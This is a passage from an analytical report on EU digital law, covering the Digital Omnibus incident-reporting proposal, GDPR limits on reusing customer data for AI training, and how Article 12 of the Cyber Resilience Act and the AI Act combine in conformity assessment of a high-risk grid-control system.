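The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Parliament has not adopted one. Talks there have paused because of divisions within the largest group, the centre-right EPP, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a December 2026 news item from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv. So this part of the package is still a proposal, and the 72-hour deadline stands. Under the Commission's plan, companies would start using the entry point 18 to 24 months after the law entered into force. Even if the law entered into force in January 2027, they would have to wait until mid-2028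 at the earliest.

### Customer data as training data

The same proposal is relevant to Kipker's warning that companies cannot simply reuse contract data to train AI. He told The Paypers that the AI Act does not directly address this problem.

The obstacle is the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, under which a company must collect personal data for a specified purpose and may not process it further in a way incompatible with that purpose. Article 6(4) lists factors for judging compatibility, including the link between the two purposes, the sensitivity of the data and the consequences for the person. The company also needs a legal ground. Performing a contract is one, but it usually doesn't cover training a model on customers' electricity consumption, because a grid operator can supply electricity without doing so. The operator might instead rely on its legitimate interests, which it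 must weigh against those of its customers. Kipker is therefore right that a company "cannot simply" reuse the data, though reuse is sometimes lawful.

Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to consider the original purpose for which someone collected personal data. Whether they may use the data still depends on the GDPR, with narrow exceptions such as for detecting bias. To train its next model on the operator's logs, the manufacturer in the grid example would need its own legal ground, because it would become a controller and no longer be acting merely on the operator's behalf. Removing the customer numbers would help only if nobody could link the readings to a household in another way.

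The Commission wants the GDPR to state that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest. This would give companies a more certain legal basis, but they would still have to weigh the interests of the people concerned.

### Does simplification weaken protection?

Stan (2026) writes in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that digital-rights groups think the Omnibus goes too far, while industry finds it too slow. Rudl (2026) writes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the Council's position would weaken data protection and open personal data to AI training. In November, a coalition that includes the French human rights league LDH urged legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification (*Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

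The proposal would also weaken employees' data protection rights, according to a European Trade Union Institute study reported by Turki (2026) for netzpolitik.org. Uber drivers, for example, have used requests for their own data to defend their rights at work. Turki also notes that the Commission did not carry out a comprehensive impact assessment.

The Council's supporters reply that the standards will stay high. *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Irish minister Helen McEntee said so when the member states agreed their position. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* provides some evidence for this, reporting that the Council kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, which determines how much the law covers.

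Braun and colleagues give a better reply, because it doesn't depend on trusting the legislators. They argue that deregulation won't solve the problem, which often lies in how the laws fit together. Where two duties serve the same aim, fulfilling one should count for the other under certain conditions. Where security requirements match in substance, compliance with one law should create a legal presumption of compliance with the rest. A company would do the work once, to the same standard. They also warn that some changes the Commission presents as technical alter the level of protection.

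The reporting plan contains both kinds of change. If companies send one report to several authorities, each authority still gets the information it gets now. But if the GDPR threshold rises to "high risk", the data protection authority would not learn of some breaches that companies must report today. In the grid example, meter readings can reveal when a household is away, and the operator would decide whether that risk was high enough to report. Kipker's 2024 statement supports the shared report but is hard to reconcile with the higher threshold, since he wanted the BSI to alert data protection authorities even when a breach was only possible.

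## How is a product with an AI component assessed under two laws?

Duplication can also arise before a product goes on sale. From December 2027, the manufacturer in the grid example will have to show in a conformity assessment that its system meets both the CRA and the AI Act. Both laws require protection against attacks, and the EU's legislators wrote Article 12 of the CRA so that manufacturers would not have to prove that protection twice.

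### How Article 12 works

Article 12 covers products with digital elements that are also high-risk AI systems. According to the text in Springlex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* (2024), such a product counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act on three conditions:

1. The product meets the security requirements in Part I of the CRA's Annex I.
2. The manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet Part II.
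3. The EU declaration of conformity, in which the manufacturer takes responsibility for compliance, demonstrates the level of cybersecurity that Article 15 requires.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) omits the third condition when it explains that a product which meets Annex I also satisfies the cybersecurity part of Article 15. This condition makes the rule almost circular, because a manufacturer benefits only if its declaration shows the protection that Article 15 already requires. Article 12 therefore spares the manufacturer paperwork and a second assessment, but little security work.

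The article also determines which procedure the manufacturer must follow. This is normally the one in Article 43 of the AI Act, which then also covers the CRA's requirements. In *The EU AI Act and cybersecurity*, a presentation by the Commission's AI Office, Jugel describes this as one conformity assessment with the AI Act as the default. If Article 43 requires an outside body (a "notified body"), the same body can also check compliance with the CRA, provided the national authority has already confirmed that it meets the CRA's criteria for such bodies.

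For most uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, though, Article 43 lets the provider assess its own system. According to a recital in the July 2026 amendment, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), biometric systems are currently the only ones on that list for which outside bodies are involved in the assessment.

On its own, this default would have created a loophole. The CRA requires outside assessment of some sensitive products, such as firewalls. A manufacturer could have avoided that assessment by adding an AI function that made the product high-risk, which would have moved it to the AI Act's self-assessment.

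Article 12(3) prevents products that the CRA lists as "important" or "critical" from avoiding its stricter procedures through self-assessment under the AI Act. If the CRA requires one of those procedures and the AI Act allows self-assessment, the CRA's procedure applies to cybersecurity. The manufacturer still assesses everything else itself under the AI Act.

Taylor Wessing illustrates the normal rule with recruiting software that ranks applicants and runs on a cloud platform. The example probably fits the rule only if customers also receive software to install, since the CRA covers cloud processing as part of a product but not as a standalone service. A recruiting tool that exists only as a website would then have to meet Article 15 of the AI Act without relying on Article 12 of the CRA.

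### The grid system as an ordinary product

The grid system in the example is high-risk under the AI Act, but its controllers are not on the CRA's list of important products. The list in the Commission's 2022 draft would have included them as industrial control systems, but the legislators removed that category.

The controllers may well contain a firewall, but that doesn't change the result. According to the CRA's recitals on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation, a product's "core functionality" determines how it is assessed. A product needs outside assessment if it is sold as a firewall, but not if it merely includes one.

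The manufacturer can therefore do the whole assessment itself:

1. It assesses the cybersecurity risks, including attacks on the AI, and builds in protection against them.
2. It checks its quality management, technical documentation and development process against the AI Act.
3. It draws up one set of technical documentation and one declaration of conformity for both laws.
4. It attaches the CE mark and registers the system.

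Oddly, an AI system that switches a region's power lines can go on sale without an outside assessment, while a firewall for a small office needs one. Under the CRA's recitals, products are important if, among other things, an attacker could use them to disrupt many other products or endanger their users. A grid controller seems to fit that description, but only products in the listed categories count as important.

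The grid operator can partly make up for this. Its supply-chain duty under NIS2 gives it a reason to demand an independent security test in the purchase contract, but a regional operator may not have enough bargaining power to get one.

### The grid system as an "important" product

Suppose the manufacturer instead sells a system whose core function is to manage the data network connecting the substations. Its AI also reroutes power if a failure in that network could overload a line. Network management systems belong to class I, the lower of the CRA's two classes of important products.

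The manufacturer of a class I product may assess cybersecurity itself if it fully applies harmonised standards, the Commission's "common specifications" or a suitable European certification scheme. If none of these exists, or if the manufacturer applies them only in part, it must bring in an outside body for the requirements that remain uncovered.

If the core function is to detect and block intrusions, the system belongs to class II and an outside body is always necessary.

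| Version of the grid product | Who assesses cybersecurity? | Who assesses the AI Act's other requirements? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary product | Manufacturer | Manufacturer |
| Class I, standards fully applied | Manufacturer | Manufacturer |
| Class I, standards missing or partly applied | Outside body, for the uncovered requirements | Manufacturer |
| Class II | Outside body | Manufacturer |

The outside body can examine the design and a sample of the product and issue a certificate, after which the manufacturer ensures that every unit matches the sample. Alternatively, it can approve and monitor the manufacturer's quality system for design, production and vulnerability handling. For class II products, a European cybersecurity certificate is a third option where a suitable scheme exists.

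Few grid products are likely to fall under this exception. According to a recital in the AI Act, components used *solely* for cybersecurity are not safety components. An AI tool that only detects intrusions in a substation would therefore not normally be high-risk, and the CRA alone would govern its assessment. Article 12(3) matters for products that combine a listed core function with a safety task, like the two above.

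"Critical" products are an even smaller group that includes smart meter gateways, the devices that connect electricity meters to a network. The Commission may make a European certificate compulsory for them, but according to the recitals it should do so only where a suitable scheme already exists. Until it does, the class II procedures apply.

### What the AI Act still requires separately

Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act covers only the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. The manufacturer must still show that the grid system is accurate and robust, that it was trained on suitable data (Article 10), and that people can oversee it and intervene (Article 14). The AI Act's requirements on risk management, logging and instructions for users also still apply.

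Robustness and cybersecurity can be hard to separate. If a broken sensor reports too low a load and the system overloads a cable, the problem is one of robustness, because Article 15 of the AI Act requires resilience against faults. If an attacker falsifies the same reading, the problem is one of cybersecurity. The engineers might use the same plausibility check against both, but they can rely on Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act only for the second.

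The CRA has some bearing on attacks specific to AI. Annex I doesn't mention data poisoning, but according to a recital, the manufacturer's CRA risk assessment should take account of it and of adversarial attacks. For example, an attacker might add false readings to the grid system's training data so that the system underestimates demand on cold evenings. Encryption and timely updates would not reveal this. A manufacturer with only these protections could hardly declare that it had reached the level required by Article 15, so it would not meet the third condition of Article 12.

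The outside body assessing a class I or class II product would have to consider such attacks as part of that risk assessment. But it needs approval only under the CRA, not the AI Act, so it may know much more about networks than about training data.

### Standards and the 2026 amendment

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a product that follows it meets the corresponding legal requirements.

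The AI Act's high-risk rules were delayed partly because standards were late. Companies also lacked guidance and compliance tools, according to consultations summarised by the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). The new start dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if the standards still aren't ready.

In 2025, the Commission asked for 41 standards under the CRA, many of them for particular categories of important products. If the standard for network management systems is missing in December 2027, and no other recognised specification or scheme is available, the manufacturer of the class I grid product will have to pay for an outside assessment instead of assessing the product itself. The manufacturer of the ordinary version can still do its own assessment without a standard, but the work will be harder.

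Approval of outside bodies has also been slow. Hanane Taidi of the TIC Council, which represents testing and certification companies, told Euronews (2025) that many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their AI Act authorities. Without those authorities, nobody could approve the outside bodies. The delay mainly affects biometric systems and AI in products such as medical devices. The grid products that need an outside body would use one approved under the CRA, and the CRA's rules for approving such bodies have applied only since June 2026.

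The July 2026 amendment did not change how the two laws fit together. It added Article 42(3) to the AI Act, which repeats the rule in Article 12(1) of the CRA. According to a recital, the aim was to make the connection more visible. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* states that the new paragraph has applied since 2 August 2026, but Hannes Snellman's *Art. 12 CRA* gives 11 December 2027 as the start date for Article 12. A manufacturer that launches a grid system in the nine days between the two laws' start dates may not be able to rely on the rule, which requires a declaration under the CRA.

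Two measures in the amendment go further to reduce duplication. The Commission must request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and EU product safety laws together. By August 2027, it must also specify where one of those laws already protects people well enough that the AI Act's requirements can be limited. Both measures apply only to the product laws listed in Annex I of the AI Act, which do not include the CRA.

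The amendment created a new uncertainty for AI in machinery. It took such AI out of most of the AI Act and left the details to the Machinery Regulation, but Article 12 of the CRA still refers high-risk AI products to Article 43 of the AI Act, which no longer applies to machines. The most sensible reading is that the maker of an AI-controlled robot must follow the CRA's procedure for cybersecurity and the Machinery Regulation's for safety. A recital in the CRA already says this of machinery in general.

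Official guidance could settle some of these questions. The Commission plans to issue guidelines on how the AI Act and the CRA interact, according to a Commission document on IPEX, a platform where EU institutions and national parliaments exchange documents.

### What Kipker has said

Kipker has no known direct analysis of Article 12. In his February 2024 slides, he wrote that general rules such as the CRA were meant to take precedence over rules for individual product groups, to prevent fragmentation. He also called the CRA's interplay with the AI Act and other laws complex, but did not explain how an assessment under both the CRA and the AI Act would work.

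The second edition of Kipker's handbook *Cybersecurity* (2023) appeared before the EU adopted the CRA. The third edition has chapters on certification, digital products and AI, according to the contents listed by the bookseller Schweitzer. These chapters may discuss Article 12, but none of their titles mention it, so it is unclear whether he thinks the article works.

In his October 2024 statement on the German NIS2 bill, Kipker opposed critics who wanted a narrower definition of managed service providers, companies that install, run or maintain IT systems for others. He argued that these companies are an essential part of the digital supply chain and that leaving some out would create gaps. But he wanted Germany to apply their NIS2 duties in step with the CRA, which would also affect some of them.

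The grid manufacturer could be such a company if it maintains the system remotely for the operator, since it may then have NIS2 duties for the service as well as CRA duties for the product. When it sends out a security update, the same engineers are probably working to meet both sets of duties. Article 12 doesn't cover this overlap, because it connects the CRA only with the AI Act. Kipker did not say what "in step" would mean in practice, for example whether proof of compliance with the CRA should also count under NIS2.

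The bill would have allowed the government to require, by regulation, that certain IT products and services have a European cybersecurity certificate before companies could use them. Kipker also asked why it relied exclusively on the EU's schemes when companies have several ways to manage risk and to prove that they do. The schemes, especially those for cloud services and 5G, had been in preparation for years, so he thought they were not yet a reliable basis for such a requirement.

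If the government required a certificate for grid controllers, the operator could not use the manufacturer's system without one, even if the system had passed its assessment under the CRA and the AI Act. Kipker was right to see this risk, but he overstated the delay. One scheme, for products such as smartcards, had existed since early 2024. The government could also have waited for a suitable scheme before requiring certificates. The CRA handles this better than the German bill did, because it gives manufacturers of critical products another procedure to follow until a certificate becomes compulsory.

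### How heavy is the burden?

Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025), in *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament's industry committee, find that the presumption of compliance in Article 12 of the CRA only partially aligns the two laws and leaves room for uncertainty about interpretation. For organisations that are covered by NIS2 and develop or use AI, they see the greatest overlap in incident reporting and supply-chain risks.

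Graux and colleagues think many of the obligations are reasonable on their own but become duplicative, inconsistent or unclear when they apply to the same company at once. They expect small European companies to suffer more than multinationals, which can absorb the costs more easily. Their executive summary gives no figures for those costs. They recommend joint guidance and mutual recognition of assessments in the short term, then limited amendments, and eventually a consolidation of EU digital law. The 2026 amendment repeated the existing CRA rule without clarifying it, so their criticism of the partial alignment still applies.

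There is little evidence from companies. Folschweiller (2026) held three online workshops between October and December 2025 for *Zwischen regulatorischem Anspruch und praktischer Umsetzbarkeit*, a study published by the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT. Seven founders from three start-up teams took part, all with experience developing digital products or AI applications.

Two of the three teams, one of them a cybersecurity company, knew the CRA. The third had never heard of it but, after a short explanation, also expected the law to affect it. The first two said that security by design, continuous documentation, vulnerability management and conformity assessment were hard to combine with short release cycles and experimental development. They also lacked staff and specialist knowledge.

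All three teams knew the AI Act, but two did not think its duties currently affected them because they did not consider their systems high-risk. Two were sceptical about its effect on innovation, while one thought clear rules could increase customers' and investors' trust.

Folschweiller acknowledges that the sample was small and German-speaking, that the findings rest on founders' self-reports, and that both laws were at an early stage. The study also contains little about double assessment. If the two teams classified their systems correctly, Article 12 does not apply to them, and they would have the same difficulties with the CRA even without the AI Act.

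Folschweiller says the two laws treat companies of every size largely the same. The 2026 amendment makes that less true of the AI Act. Small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps may submit simplified technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept, and all small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified quality management system. These changes will reduce the paperwork, but the founders also worried about finding people who could do the security work.
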